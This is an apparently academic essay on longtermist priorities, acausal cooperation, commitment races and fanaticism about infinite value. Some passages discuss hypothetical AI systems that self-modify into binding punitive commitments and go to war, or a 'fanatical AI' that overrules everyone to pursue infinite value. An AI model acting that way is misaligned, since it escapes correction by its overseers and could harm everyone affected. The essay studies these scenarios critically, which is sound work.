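Most of the practical advice is familiar. Oesterheld recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure our wiser descendants cooperate with distant agents. Finnveden argues in *Implications of ECL* that those descendants will be better placed to act because they will know more about which values exist elsewhere and will be making the immediate decisions about how to use large parts of the universe. He would therefore leave most questions to them and help humanity become a healthy and philosophically competent civilization, which he notes was already important.

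Some present priorities would change. If humanity died out, aliens or another species on Earth might eventually settle much of the space we would have reached. Finnveden roughly estimates that about a third of that space would stay empty if only aliens could replace us, and that there is a one-in-three chance that intelligence never evolves again on Earth. Together, these estimates imply that about a tenth of the space would stay empty on average. Someone who valued the replacements' goals as much as our own would therefore consider extinction about a tenth as bad as someone who gave those goals no value would.

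Finnveden would be surprised if cooperation required giving random alien values more than half the weight of our own, so at least half the loss from extinction would remain. He expects the argument to lower the priority of preventing extinction from causes other than AI by less than a factor of two. A similar argument slightly lowers the priority of preventing an AI takeover, so the relative priority of the two changes even less.

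The theory would also affect how altruists treat one another. Some longtermists mainly want to create happy futures, while others mainly want to prevent suffering. Finnveden thinks each group should help the other when that takes little sacrifice, and avoid projects that would badly harm what the other cares about. Acting this way is evidence that people with the opposite priorities, on planets where *they* have the advantage, will show the same restraint. He guesses that his own choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his.

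Suffering might also deserve more attention on this view, because many species could dislike pain without sharing any particular human picture of a good life. If ten times as many agents shared a person's concern about suffering as shared that person's hopes for the future, but their choices correlated only half as strongly with the person's, preventing suffering would become five times as valuable. That would strengthen the case for caution about creating universes full of evolved life.

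#### What AI systems value and how they decide

Whoever controls the future will decide whether to cooperate with distant civilizations, and that may be an AI. Oesterheld suggests that the most important task may be to ensure that superintelligent AI reasons correctly about decision theory. An AI that shared our values could still fail to cooperate if it considered only the causal effects of its actions.

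Finnveden also considers AI that doesn't share our values. Developers might at least avoid making it spiteful or unwilling to compromise, which would improve its dealings with other civilizations. He guesses that cooperation with distant evolved civilizations makes this work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable, though he calls the numbers behind this guess "terrible". In *Implications of ECL* he says that an AI sympathetic to this kind of cooperation might spare humanity, perhaps leaving us a solar system, if enough distant agents cared about young civilizations like ours.

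Bostrom has suggested that the preferences of other civilizations may affect how we should build AI. One of his ideas, which Finnveden mentions, is "value porosity", which roughly means giving an AI goals that other powerful agents could easily influence. This might make the AI's dealings with them go especially well. But it would also give them some control over our future before we knew what they wanted, and a mature civilization could make that choice with better information.

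The case for changing budgets now is therefore modest. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) hosted some of this research, but CLR's *Overview* of the subject says it is not currently a research priority there. For most purposes, the hypothesis still seems to favor growing wiser before acting, although the learning this involves poses a problem.

### When learning first destroys value

Once you know something, your act is no longer evidence about it. Oesterheld illustrates this with a new round of Hofstadter's game. A player is about to post a card marked C when the postal worker, who predicts these games almost perfectly, reveals that 18 of the other 19 players will send D. Sending C would now earn $2 and sending D would earn $7, so the player switches. But the postal worker tells every player a similar story, so nearly everyone switches, and the news leaves them with about $5 each instead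 of $38.

Learning that all the others had sent C would have been just as harmful, because a player who knew this could earn $43 by sending D instead of $38 by sending C. A mature civilization might face this problem on a large scale. If it used its computing power to work out what distant civilizations had already decided, its own choices would no longer be evidence about those decisions, and it would lose a reason to cooperate. Finnveden notes that people who use evidential decision theory can influence only what they haven't yet learned about. He adds that we have no fully specified decision theory under which information is never harmful.

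Knowledge about the world can be as harmful as knowledge about other agents. In a case called counterfactual mugging, a perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. On heads, the predictor pays the player $10,000, but only if the player would have paid the $100 on tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
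| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a player who can commit to paying should do so. Once the player knows that the coin landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing, since the $10,000 was available only on heads. A player who waits to see the coin and then does what looks best will refuse. The predictor foresees this, so that player would have received nothing on heads either, and does $4,950 worse in expectation than a player who committed.

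Good's theorem about free information doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that observing doesn't affect the events on which success depends. Here, a player who looks before deciding will refuse on tails, and the predictor responds to that refusal by removing the prize on heads. In terms of Ahmed and Salow's tax analogy, it is as if choosing the best system for one state ruined another state's income.

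*Beyond Astronomical Waste* mentions a cosmic version of this case. Before knowing which universe they would live in, total utilitarians would agree to give up influence in small universes in exchange for influence in much larger ones, where more lives were at stake. Discovering that our universe is fairly small is then like seeing tails. Wei Dai had earlier suggested that a total utilitarian might still act as if the deal had been made, though he allowed that there are various reasons not to. A civilization that decided only after surveying its universe would never keep such an agreement.

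One remedy is to be "updateless", which means asking what one would have committed to before receiving the information. An updateless player pays the $100 and sends C whatever the postal worker predicts. This changes nothing in ordinary life. Someone who bites into a rotten apple throws it away, as they would have planned to do had they considered the possibility in advance.

### Commitment races

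Updatelessness makes it attractive to commit early, before learning anything that might undermine the commitment. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warns that this can start a race. Agents who choose acts only for their expected consequences, and don't care how their options arose, give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse for them. They also make threats when they expect others to give in. This gives an advantage to whoever commits first, such as a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window while speeding toward another car.

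Committing "first" here means committing before learning what the other side has committed to, which need not be earlier in time. Two civilizations that will never meet could be in a race if each can work out how the other reasons. Kokotajlo thinks such a race would be especially intense, because agents whose reasoning others can observe can't bluff.

The race can harm everyone, as in this invented example. Two agents are dividing something worth 100. Each can either think first or immediately commit to accepting no less than 80.

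| | The other side commits to 80 | The other side thinks first |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit to 80** | 0 | 80 |
| **Think first** | 20 | 50 |

If the other side commits with probability *p*, committing has an expected value of 80 × (1 − *p*), and thinking first has an expected value of 20 × *p* + 50 × (1 − *p*). Committing is better whenever *p* is below 60%. If both sides commit with 60% probability, both get nothing in 36% of cases, and each side's expected value is 32, compared with 50 if both thought first.

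Good intentions don't prevent this. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two artificial general intelligences think briefly about game theory, then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand, so when they meet many years later, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments force them into all-out war. Kokotajlo thinks that if an AI with our values got into fights like this across the universe, we might wish we had built one with pointless goals instead.

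He doesn't claim that disaster is likely, and he allows that agents will weigh the advantages of committing early against those of thinking longer. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* observes that the idea of a commitment race doesn't seem to make much sense if agents engage only in Oesterheld's kind of acausal cooperation. These agents help one another because they reason alike, and nobody has to observe or threaten anyone. Finnveden suggests that spreading the idea of this cooperation might discourage premature commitments, because they are so uncooperative.

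But if races do occur, they threaten the convergence claim more directly than anything else about acausal influence. A civilization that puts off every decision until it is wise may find that others have already claimed the best bargains. Committing now would then be a direct bet that could lead to a much larger share or to catastrophe.

### Committing to reflect

A defender of the convergence claim can reply that people could commit to a policy of reflection, in which they learn as much as possible and then act as they would have committed to act before learning it. This would let them keep their influence without binding themselves in ignorance. In counterfactual mugging, a player who follows this policy can look at the coin, pay the $100 if it shows tails, and keep the full expected value of $4,950.

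It also does well in Oesterheld's kind of cooperation. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden asks what sort of successor an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would want to create. He argues that the successor should help the agents its creator correlated with, even if it no longer correlates with them. It should also keep investigating who those agents were. If learning more could show that a deal isn't worthwhile, it should gather that evidence if doing so takes few enough resources. A civilization could therefore grow wiser without giving up cooperation, as long as it kept acting on its ancestors' reasons for helping others.

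Finnveden assumes that agents don't predict or observe one another's choices, which is an important limit on the result. The assumption excludes counterfactual mugging, where the simple policy succeeds anyway, and commitment races, where it may not. In the division game, for example, someone who announces that they will reflect first encourages the other side to commit to 80.

They could protect themselves by adding a rule against exploitation. If they refuse every demand above 50, nobody who knows this will gain by demanding 80. But two sides that use this rule and disagree slightly about fairness could end up with nothing, as in Kokotajlo's example. A softer rule is to accept unfair demands just rarely enough that making them gains nothing. They could accept a demand for 80 60% of the time, leaving the other side with an expected 48. A demand for 55 might come from an honest disagreement,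 so they could accept it 90% of the time. The other side would then expect 49.5, which is still less than 50, and small disagreements would rarely cause a disaster.

The softer rule helps only if the other side learns of it before committing, and nobody has shown that it would work among agents who examine one another's reasoning. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a superintelligence (ASI) could resist acausal pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw and now argues only that the solution might stop a small conflict between commitments from escalating.

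When we reflect, we also have to decide how much of our present ignorance to preserve. Suppose a player commits to paying in counterfactual mugging, believing the coin is fair, when a little more thought would have shown that both sides are tails. A strictly updateless player still pays the $100 because the deal looked good when they committed, even though they never had any chance of winning $10,000. A civilization that bound itself to today's probabilities could likewise spend its whole future keeping bargains based on our mistakes.

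It is therefore safest to learn how such bargains work before learning how a particular one turned out. A civilization following this order would study ethics and decision theory before using its computers to find out what distant agents have done or what they demand. It would lose little by waiting, since nobody now knows how to find this out. This order also makes the advice to grow wiser more specific, because some knowledge would be better to acquire late.

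In this situation, people benefit from being bad at making unbreakable commitments. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself. He also describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly that would have gone if she had been able to commit to it. An AI may be able to make such commitments, because someone can change its code.

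So the most urgent task is to keep early AI systems from making such commitments on our behalf. Finnveden suggests it might be good to prevent them from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent. Developers could also require a delay before any commitment becomes binding, although that might start a new race over what to do when the delay ends. We would lose something by either measure if rivals really are claiming bargains in the meantime. But anyone competing with them today would have to choose a commitment without knowing who the rivals are, what they want or whether they exist.

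## Would someone who puts infinite value first keep ordinary priorities?

On several exotic hypotheses, the best plan is to help a mature civilization arise and let it decide what to do. People who put infinite value first and people who care about ordinary happiness can both accept this plan, but for different reasons. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith imagines a fanatic who kisses her children and prevents genocides only because these acts might help bring about an infinite payoff. She behaves like anyone else as long as kindness improves the odds, but she would be cruel if cruelty improved them slightly more.

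### A cruel state with slightly better odds

In *All of Derek Shiller's Comments + Replies*, Shiller makes this point against Bentham's Bulldog, whose long defense of fanaticism concluded that fanatics should donate to longtermist charities. Shiller often gets the sense that people drawn to fanaticism think it makes little difference to what they should support, and finds this implausible. Fanatics might well support longtermist causes, but the projects they chose would look strange. A galaxy full of happy people would not matter to them for its own sake. If a "stable totalitarian hellscape" offered even a slightly better chance of infinite value, they should spend their money on that.

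We can use Bostrom's extended decision rule to see when a fanatic would make this choice. The rule ranks options by the chance of infinite good minus the chance of infinite bad. The numbers used here are invented.

| Future | Chance of infinite good | Chance of infinite bad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy galactic civilization | 10 in a million | 2 in a million | 8 in a million |
| Tyranny that handles infinite projects carefully | 11 in a million | 2 in a million | 9 in a million |
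| Tyranny that handles them carelessly | 11 in a million | 6 in a million | 5 in a million |

The fanatic prefers the careful tyranny, even if its subjects suffer for billions of years, because finite suffering can only break ties.

A tyranny might have some advantages, since it could stop reckless laboratories from creating universes and lock in one project for millions of years. But rulers who torment their subjects are unlikely to use their power to create infinite happiness for others, and a state that punishes dissent will have trouble finding its own philosophical mistakes. The careless tyranny therefore seems more likely than the careful one. A fanatic who agrees with that estimate will support the happy civilization, but only as long as the estimate holds.

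The same disagreement arises over less extreme choices, such as the world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the surviving future 5% less valuable. An ordinary longtermist should reject it, because the loss is larger than the gain. A fanatic should accept it if the 5% consists only of lost freedom and happiness, and survivors remain just as likely to obtain infinite value.

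### An AI devoted to infinite value

Shiller suggests that the fanatic's best plan might be to fill the universe with computers that try to work out how to produce infinite value on every conceivable picture of reality. The computers would run until the heat death of the universe, when almost no usable energy remains, before anyone tried to act. Most people would never choose such a future, so Shiller thinks a fanatic might want a "fanatical AI" rather than an aligned one.

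A fanatic would have trouble knowing when to stop the computers. Another year of research might always improve the odds slightly, and a year's delay loses only a finite amount of value, so waiting would always look better than acting. Dwindling energy would eventually force a decision. In a universe that allowed endless computation, the computers might run forever and never produce anything.

A more immediate problem for the devoted AI is that its makers would have to tell it what counts as infinitely good. Carlsmith shows how badly this could go with a rule that resembles Bostrom's. The rule ranks worlds with infinite pleasure and only finite pain at the top, and treats all worlds with infinite pleasure and infinite pain as incomparable or equal. Suppose infinitely many people live in bliss forever, but each gets a speck of dust in the eye once. Their world contains infinite pleasure and,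 counting all the specks, infinite pain. An AI that followed the rule would trade this world for a near certainty that infinitely many people are tortured forever, with one lollipop each, if the trade also brought a minuscule chance of a single slightly happy lizard that lives forever.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a fanatic should worry about such mistakes. Suppose infinite value is possible and an AI devoted to it would certainly pursue it, with a 60% chance of doing infinite good and a 40% chance of doing infinite harm because its makers had misunderstood what they wanted. Infinite good is then 20 percentage points more likely than infinite harm. An aligned AI would leave the decision to people, who might have only a 30% chance of ever pursuing infinite value. But if they first studied the question for a very long time, they might do infinite good in 95% of those cases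 and infinite harm in 5%. The gap is then 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.05), or 27 points. If the other numbers stay the same, the devoted AI is the better choice only if its makers have more than about a 64% chance of getting its goal right.

A fanatic could also try to make the people advised by an aligned AI more interested in infinite value. If that raised the 30% to 40%, the difference would rise to 36 points. This approach is close to Dai's proposal for AI that corrects its users' philosophical mistakes, and it is much less alarming than wanting an AI that overrules everyone.

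### Does uncertainty about ethics restore ordinary priorities?

Bentham's Bulldog replied to Shiller that fanaticism had made only a modest difference, a shift toward longtermism. In this reply, one of the more plausible sources of infinite value is the possibility that God exists and that people who help one another strengthen a relationship that will last forever. If so, seeking infinite value usually means doing conventionally good things. Bentham's Bulldog also thought people should be somewhat uncertain about ethics and should therefore want AI to reflect.

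The religious hypothesis counts against the tyranny, since a state that sets people against one another would prevent infinitely valuable relationships in every generation. But it has to be weighed against other hypotheses. For anyone who distinguishes between sizes of infinity, a way to create infinitely many immortal people would be worth more than any finite number of eternal friendships.

One version of the appeal to uncertainty is that someone might be unsure which infinite outcomes are good. That is a strong reason to let an AI reflect before it acts, but it doesn't favor an aligned AI over a fanatical one, because the fanatical computers Shiller describes would do almost nothing except reflect.

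Someone might instead be unsure whether infinite value should come first at all. A person who gives fanaticism a 50% chance of being correct might hope to give ordinary happiness about half the weight in their decisions. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that this hope is mistaken. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that value has an upper limit and that it has none, and receives three offers:

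- Offer A pays 50,000 units of value if value has a limit.
- Offer B pays 10 billion units if value has no limit.
- Offer C gives a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinitely many units if value has no limit.

B seems better than A because it is just as likely to deliver value and would deliver far more. B and C deliver nothing unless value has no limit, and anyone who maximizes expected value without a limit would find C better than B. So C is better than A, and the person should act like a fanatic despite being only half convinced. Bentham's Bulldog thinks similar reasoning works even for someone who gives fanaticism a 1 in 10 billion chance of being true.

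If this argument succeeds, uncertainty about ethics gives us reason to reflect but almost no reason to protect ordinary happiness, and Shiller's objection stands. A critic could reject the step from A to B, which compares amounts of value across two different moral theories. Shiller accepts that theories that recognize more reasons will carry more weight if people maximize expected value across theories, and advises those who dislike this result to find another way of deciding under moral uncertainty.

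### When agreement is suspicious

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis, a writer on effective altruism, gives a reason to distrust the convergence claim. In an imaginary conversation, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says that she mainly cares about human welfare, and Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too. The best project for one aim is usually not the best for another, so Eleanor should suspect that Oliver likes opera and is looking for reasons to support it.

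The more hypotheses there are, the less likely they are to favor the same project by coincidence. Suppose six hypotheses independently rank 100 possible projects. The chance that the same project comes first in all six rankings is 1 in 10 billion. If someone reports such a match, either the rankings are related or the person has made a mistake.

Longtermists also have a motive to conclude that fanatics should have the same priorities as they do. Beckstead (2013) argued that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important, and acknowledged that the simplest plausible assumptions behind this view imply fanaticism about infinite value. This is embarrassing for people who find fanaticism absurd. If fanatics and ordinary longtermists should do the same things, longtermists can accept the implication without changing what they do. That conclusion is as convenient for them as Oliver's second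 argument is for him.

People with different aims can agree without bias when those aims require the same means. A mountaineer and a novelist, for example, both have reason to look after their health and save some money. Humanity's survival is useful in much the same way. An ordinary longtermist wants to increase *S* × *Q*, where *S* is humanity's chance of survival and *Q* is the expected value of the future if it survives. A fanatic wants to increase *S* × *R*, where *R* is survivors' chance of producing infinite good minus their chance of producing infinite bad. If *Q* and *R* are both positive, raising *S* by a tenth raises both products by a tenth, so the longtermist and the fanatic both have reason to make survival more likely.

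The longtermist and the fanatic have no such reason to agree about *Q* and *R*. A project that doubled survivors' happiness without affecting their interest in infinite value would be very valuable to the longtermist and useless to the fanatic. They might also divide their budgets differently. If *R* is easier to raise than *Q*, the fanatic should spend less on survival than the longtermist does, just as the novelist should spend less time in the gym than the mountaineer. Hypotheses with deadlines also lead to different priorities, because a shared means is useless to someone who can't use it in time.

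As we should therefore expect, fanatics and ordinary longtermists both want civilization to survive, but it would be very surprising if they also wanted the same research grants, laws and kind of AI.

### Should anyone study exotic hypotheses now?

Research is one place where their budgets might differ. Shiller describes an extreme version called "absurdist research", the search for far-fetched ways to produce enormous value that nobody can completely rule out. Few people do this, because researchers usually ask which ideas the evidence supports. Suppose the search has a one in a quintillion chance of finding an idea that itself has a one in a quintillion chance of being true, for a combined chance of 10⁻³⁶. If the idea would multiply the value of the world by 10³⁰¹, as a thousand doublings would, the search multiplies expected value by about 10²⁶⁵.

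Shiller also points out an obstacle for anyone who takes this as advice, which is that we have no good way to tell a hypothesis with a one in a trillion chance of being true from one with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance. A list of a thousand absud ideas would be little use to people who couldn't rank them. They would first have to improve their methods for judging tiny probabilities, which is a fairly conventional project in philosophy and statistics. Building a better educated society may serve the same purpose, as Bostrom noted of research on infinite value generally.

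One reason to leave the work to our successors is that today's work might be worth little to them. Philosophers have concentrated on the smallest infinity, the size of the collection 1, 2, 3 and so on. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that any collection has more subsets than members, so there is always a larger infinity. Carlsmith expects even the next few infinities to break whatever ethical principles people devise for the smallest. A theory that took decades to develop could fail when applied to a world with one person for every real number.

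One critic of Carlsmith's essay thinks the topic already gets too much attention. Borrowing an idea from Stuart Armstrong, the critic compares moral theorists to a computer program that has been shown only small black cats. The program then fails to classify large gray housecats as cats and misclassifies small black dogs as cats. People may be making the same mistake when they apply moral rules drawn from ordinary cases to infinite ones. The critic adds that ideas become well known because they are plausible or because they are interesting, so a very interesting idea needs stronger evidence than its fame suggests.

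Researchers may also choose these topics for bad reasons. Althaus, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, reports spending too much time thinking about laboratory universes and acausal trade. Neglected topics tend to be intellectually interesting, and they appeal to people who enjoy being contrarian. Althaus also suspects a bias toward worldviews in which one's own work can have an enormous impact.

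These are good reasons to keep the field small, but a small field would take very little away from other work. Suppose 10,000 people work on preventing extinction, and together they raise humanity's chance of survival from 79% to 80%. Moving ten of them to research on infinite value would lower that chance by about a thousandth of a percentage point, which reduces a fanatic's chance of success by about 1 part in 80,000. If the research had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of making survivors a fifth more likely to use an infinite opportunity well, it would add 1 part in 50,000, more than enough to make up for the loss. Moving 5,000 people would be much harder to justify, because the later researchers would probably find less and losing half the people working on survival would be serious.

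The ten researchers should concentrate on finding deadlines and irreversible mistakes, because their successors could easily redo the rest of the work. Publishing also has risks. A paper explaining why laboratory universes would be a moral disaster might lead someone to try building one.

The reader of Shiller's post who compared work on larger infinities with work on extinction risk in effect suggested that *R* may now be easier to raise than *S*. The reader argued that work on larger infinities is neglected and that early decisions may lock in what later generations care about. A neglected problem often has some easy first steps, but nobody has described a project that would take one.

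### How much of the universe does an infinite project need?

Fanatics and ordinary longtermists may also disagree about resources. A total utilitarian values every additional galaxy as much as the last, but *On infinite ethics* reports Beckstead's suggestion that infinite projects may not scale this way.

The difference matters most for gambles, such as the earlier choice between one galaxy for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. The table gives the chance of producing infinite value, where *p* is the chance of producing it with a billion galaxies.

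| What the project needs | One galaxy for certain | One in a billion chance of a billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| One galaxy is enough | *p* | *p* ÷ 1 billion |
| Every galaxy improves the odds equally | *p* ÷ 1 billion | *p* ÷ 1 billion |
| It needs at least a thousand galaxies | 0 | *p* ÷ 1 billion |

If one galaxy is enough for the project, a fanatic should be far more cautious than a total utilitarian. A gamble with an 80% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of a civilization ten times as large doubles the expected number of happy people, so a total utilitarian should accept it. The fanatic should refuse, because the gamble cuts the project's chance of success by four-fifths and the extra space adds nothing. But if the project needs a thousand galaxies, a fanatic with only one has nothing to lose by gambling it.

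Additional galaxies might also allow more attempts. If each galaxy had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 galaxies would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 would have more than a 99% chance. After that, more space would hardly help. It wouldn't help at all if the main uncertainty were whether the laws of physics allow infinite value, because then every attempt would succeed or fail for the same reason.

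Beckstead's point is weaker for people who distinguish between sizes of infinity. In Ord's hyperreal notation, one galaxy of endlessly running computers might produce a value of ω, and a thousand would produce 1,000ω. Each extra galaxy then adds as much value as the last, as it does for a total utilitarian, so the fanatic should accept the 80% risk of extinction. Whether putting infinite value first makes people cautious or reckless therefore depends on how to compare infinite values, which philosophers haven't settled.

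Putting infinite value first makes less difference to how fast humanity should expand. Suppose the expansion of the universe puts a billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. A total utilitarian should accept a delay of nearly ten million years if it makes survival 1% more likely than it was. A fanatic who needs only one galaxy should accept an even longer delay. Both should therefore give safety priority over speed. In practice, though, the risk of extinction while waiting would limit the delay long before the loss of galaxies did. If that risk were 0.1% each century, about a thousand years of delay would cancel the benefit for both of them.

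If a fanatic needs little space, sharing the universe could also be easier. The fanatic might be content with one galaxy and leave the rest to people who want ordinary happy lives. Shiller has worked on a model in which different moral views bargain over a budget, and found that the results depend heavily on what happens if they fail to agree. Anyone who is happy with that outcome has disproportionate bargaining power. A fanatic who would otherwise get no galaxy would be in a weak position, but would also be asking for very little. The arrangement would break down if either side feared that the other might create infinite suffering, since one galaxy might be enough for that too.

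### What would change today

Whether someone who puts infinite value first would keep ordinary priorities depends on whose priorities count as ordinary. Longtermists already spend most of their effort on the future, so their priorities would change less. The change would be large for most people, who care far more about those alive now.

Bostrom thinks that ending world hunger would probably improve the odds of infinite value, which may reassure people who want to keep ordinary priorities. But other ways of spending the money might improve those odds more. Suppose $10,000 could save two lives and, by making society slightly more stable, raise humanity's chance of survival by 1 in 10¹². If spending the same money directly on preventing extinction would raise that chance by 1 in 10⁹, a fanatic, who puts infinite value first, should choose the direct route, because the two lives count only as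 a tiebreaker. The same reasoning applies to animal charities, and Shiller remarks that a fanatic would have to contort themselves to justify giving anything to shrimp welfare.

Acausal influence could make the two lives relevant to the decision again. If infinitely many distant counterparts make the same choice as the donor, each also saves two people, so the donor again has to compare saving lives now with protecting the future.

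The table compares the priorities of an ordinary longtermist with those of someone who puts exotic value first. It leaves out hypotheses that reward evangelism or creating quantum branches today.

| Choice today | Ordinary longtermist | Someone who puts exotic value first | Does its priority change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing extinction risk | Protects a large and happy future | Protects the chance of infinite value | Hardly, unless survivors are about as likely to do infinite harm as infinite good |
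| Shaping AI's values | Wants AI that helps people flourish | Wants AI that also takes infinite value seriously and avoids infinite harm | It stays high, but the aim changes |
| Speed of development | Puts safety before speed | Puts safety before speed, with even less concern for lost galaxies if one is enough | Hardly |
| Research on infinities | Has little reason to fund it | Funds a small group to look for deadlines and irreversible mistakes | It rises from almost nothing to a modest level |
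| Poverty relief | Values the lives saved, but usually ranks it below protecting the future | Values it mainly for its effect on the odds of infinite value | It falls, unless acausal influence makes saving lives infinitely valuable too |

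## What if the values cannot be compared, or tiny probabilities should be ignored?

Nearly every comparison so far has relied on multiplying the value of an outcome by its probability. This method fails if nobody can rank infinite outcomes, or if we know too little about the distant future to tell which acts improve it. People who think a tiny chance of vast value deserves no weight will also reject it. Preserving civilization might still be good advice in each case, but for different reasons.

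### Infinite worlds without a ranking

Comparison fails most simply through infinitarian paralysis, the result that no finite act can change an infinite total. In a finite universe, however large, acts still change the total. Bostrom notes that if a hundred thousand other planets had each had a holocaust, the one on Earth would still add millions of ruined lives. In an infinite universe, even average utilitarians face the problem, because a finite change does not change the average welfare of an infinite population.

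Carlsmith avoids paralysis by counting the value an act adds instead of the total. This works as long as everything beyond our reach stays the same, but it doesn't tell us how to choose between two acts that lead to different infinite worlds, such as creating one baby universe or another.

In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith uses two worlds that contain the same infinite line of people to show how hard that choice can be. In World A, every fourth person has a good life, worth 1. In World B, every second person does. All the other lives are worth 0.

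| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

According to the Pareto principle, a world is better if it is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody. World B is better for persons 3, 7, 11 and so on, and worse for nobody, so it is the better world.

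Impartiality, which Carlsmith calls agent-neutrality, implies that it doesn't matter who has which life. If we can pair each person in one world with a person in the other whose life is equally good, and leave nobody out, the worlds are equally good. We can pair the first happy person in A with the first happy person in B, the second with the second, and so on. We can pair the people whose lives are worth 0 in the same way. So the worlds are equally good, which contradicts Pareto. With only 100 people, World A would have 25 good lives and World B would have 50, so we couldn't pair them all and there would be no conflict.

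Carlsmith's impression is that more philosophers give up impartiality than Pareto. Many of them compare the value inside a region of space and time as the region grows. Bostrom illustrates the idea with an immortal person whose days could be worth 2, 2, 2, 2 and so on, or 1, 3, 1, 1 and so on. The two lives have the same total value after the second day, and the first has more from the third day onward, so it is better.

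This approach is probably Carlsmith's favorite, but it has strange results. Imagine an infinite line of planets, each with a happy society that never meets the others. Pulling all the planets an inch closer together packs more happiness into each region, so the approach implies that it would be worth adding any finite number of hellish worlds to do this, even though nobody on the planets would notice the move. The approach also needs a way to match up places in the two worlds being compared, and there may be no way to do this for two baby universes with different numbers of dimensions.

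Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, are fairly optimistic about extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds. On many of the possible extensions, people who can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe can reason as if only that part existed, which protects the ordinary case for longtermism. But they admit that substantial problems remain unresolved for physical scenarios in which we have infinite predictable effects, which they consider improbable but not impossible. Endless computation and baby universes are scenarios of this kind, so the unresolved problems arise in the cases where the convergence claim most needs the theory.

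Even so, the convergence claim requires fewer theoretical assumptions than fanaticism does. When preserving civilization and a direct bet both aim to create the same new universe, as in the earlier comparison of preventing nuclear war and funding a physics laboratory, we can choose whichever is more likely to produce it. We only have to believe that creating that universe is better than not creating it, and that preserving civilization is no worse in other respects. The comparison becomes hard again when the direct bet aims at a different outcome, such as heaven, or when nobody can tell whether the new universe would be good.

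### When the expected value is undefined

Expected value can be undefined even if every possible outcome has finite value. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson 2026) explains this with the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, the outcome is worth 2ⁿ/*n* if *n* is odd and −2ⁿ/*n* if *n* is even.

| First heads | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
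|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

The expected value should be the sum of the last column. In the order shown, the sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on approaches about 0.69. But if we take two losses after each gain, as in 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8, the sum of the same numbers approaches about 0.35. We can get any total by choosing the right order. The order reflects only how we chose to list the possibilities, so the game has no expected value, and expected value theory can't rank it against anything, including another copy of itself.

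The Cauchy distribution causes the same problem with a smooth curve. It gives each value *v* a probability density of 1/(π(1 + *v*²)), so gains and losses of the same size are equally likely. Very large values are rare, but still common enough that the gains contribute infinity to the expected value and the losses contribute minus infinity, which leaves the total undefined. The symmetry of the curve does not make the expected value zero, because the answer depends on how we extend the range of values we count. If we count values between −*V* and *V*, the answer is zero for every *V*. If we count values between −*V* and 2*V*, it approaches about 0.22 as *V* grows.

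Wilkinson thinks the real future may be like this. In his model, civilization spreads in clusters, perhaps around distant galaxies, and each cluster may die out or found another. The expansion of the universe eventually isolates the clusters, as new baby universes would, so no single disaster can reach them all. If a cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die, enormous futures remain fairly probable. In Wilkinson's simplified version, which he calls the Aquila game, making the future a hundred times larger makes it only about ten times less likely. Larger futures therefore contribute more and more to the expected value, positively if life in the clusters is good and negatively if it is bad.

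Wilkinson argues that we don't know that growth must eventually stop, and that his model doesn't require an infinite future. Considering the model unlikely doesn't avoid the problem, because an option with any chance of leading to the Aquila game also has no expected value. If he is right, people who rely on expected value alone cannot say that preventing a nuclear war is better than starting one.

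#### Wilkinson's repair

Wilkinson tests several extensions of expected value theory on simple choices. One, Relative Expectation Theory, matches the outcomes of two options in order from worst to best, then averages the differences. He defends another extension, Invariant Value Theory.

| Choice | Expected value alone | Relative Expectation Theory | Invariant Value Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two breakfast cereals with the same effect on the future | No answer | Equally good | Equally good |
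| Save a life, or do nothing | No answer | Save the life | Save the life |
| Make future lives more likely to be good, or do nothing | No answer | Improve future lives | Improve future lives |
| Make human extinction less likely, or do nothing | No answer | No answer | It depends on whether the future leans good or bad |

Invariant Value Theory works in three steps:

1. Line up an option's possible outcomes from worst to best.
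2. Ignore an equal share of the probability at each end, such as the worst 1% and the best 1%, and compute the expected value of the rest.
3. Shrink the ignored share toward zero. If the result approaches a fixed number, that number is the value of the option.

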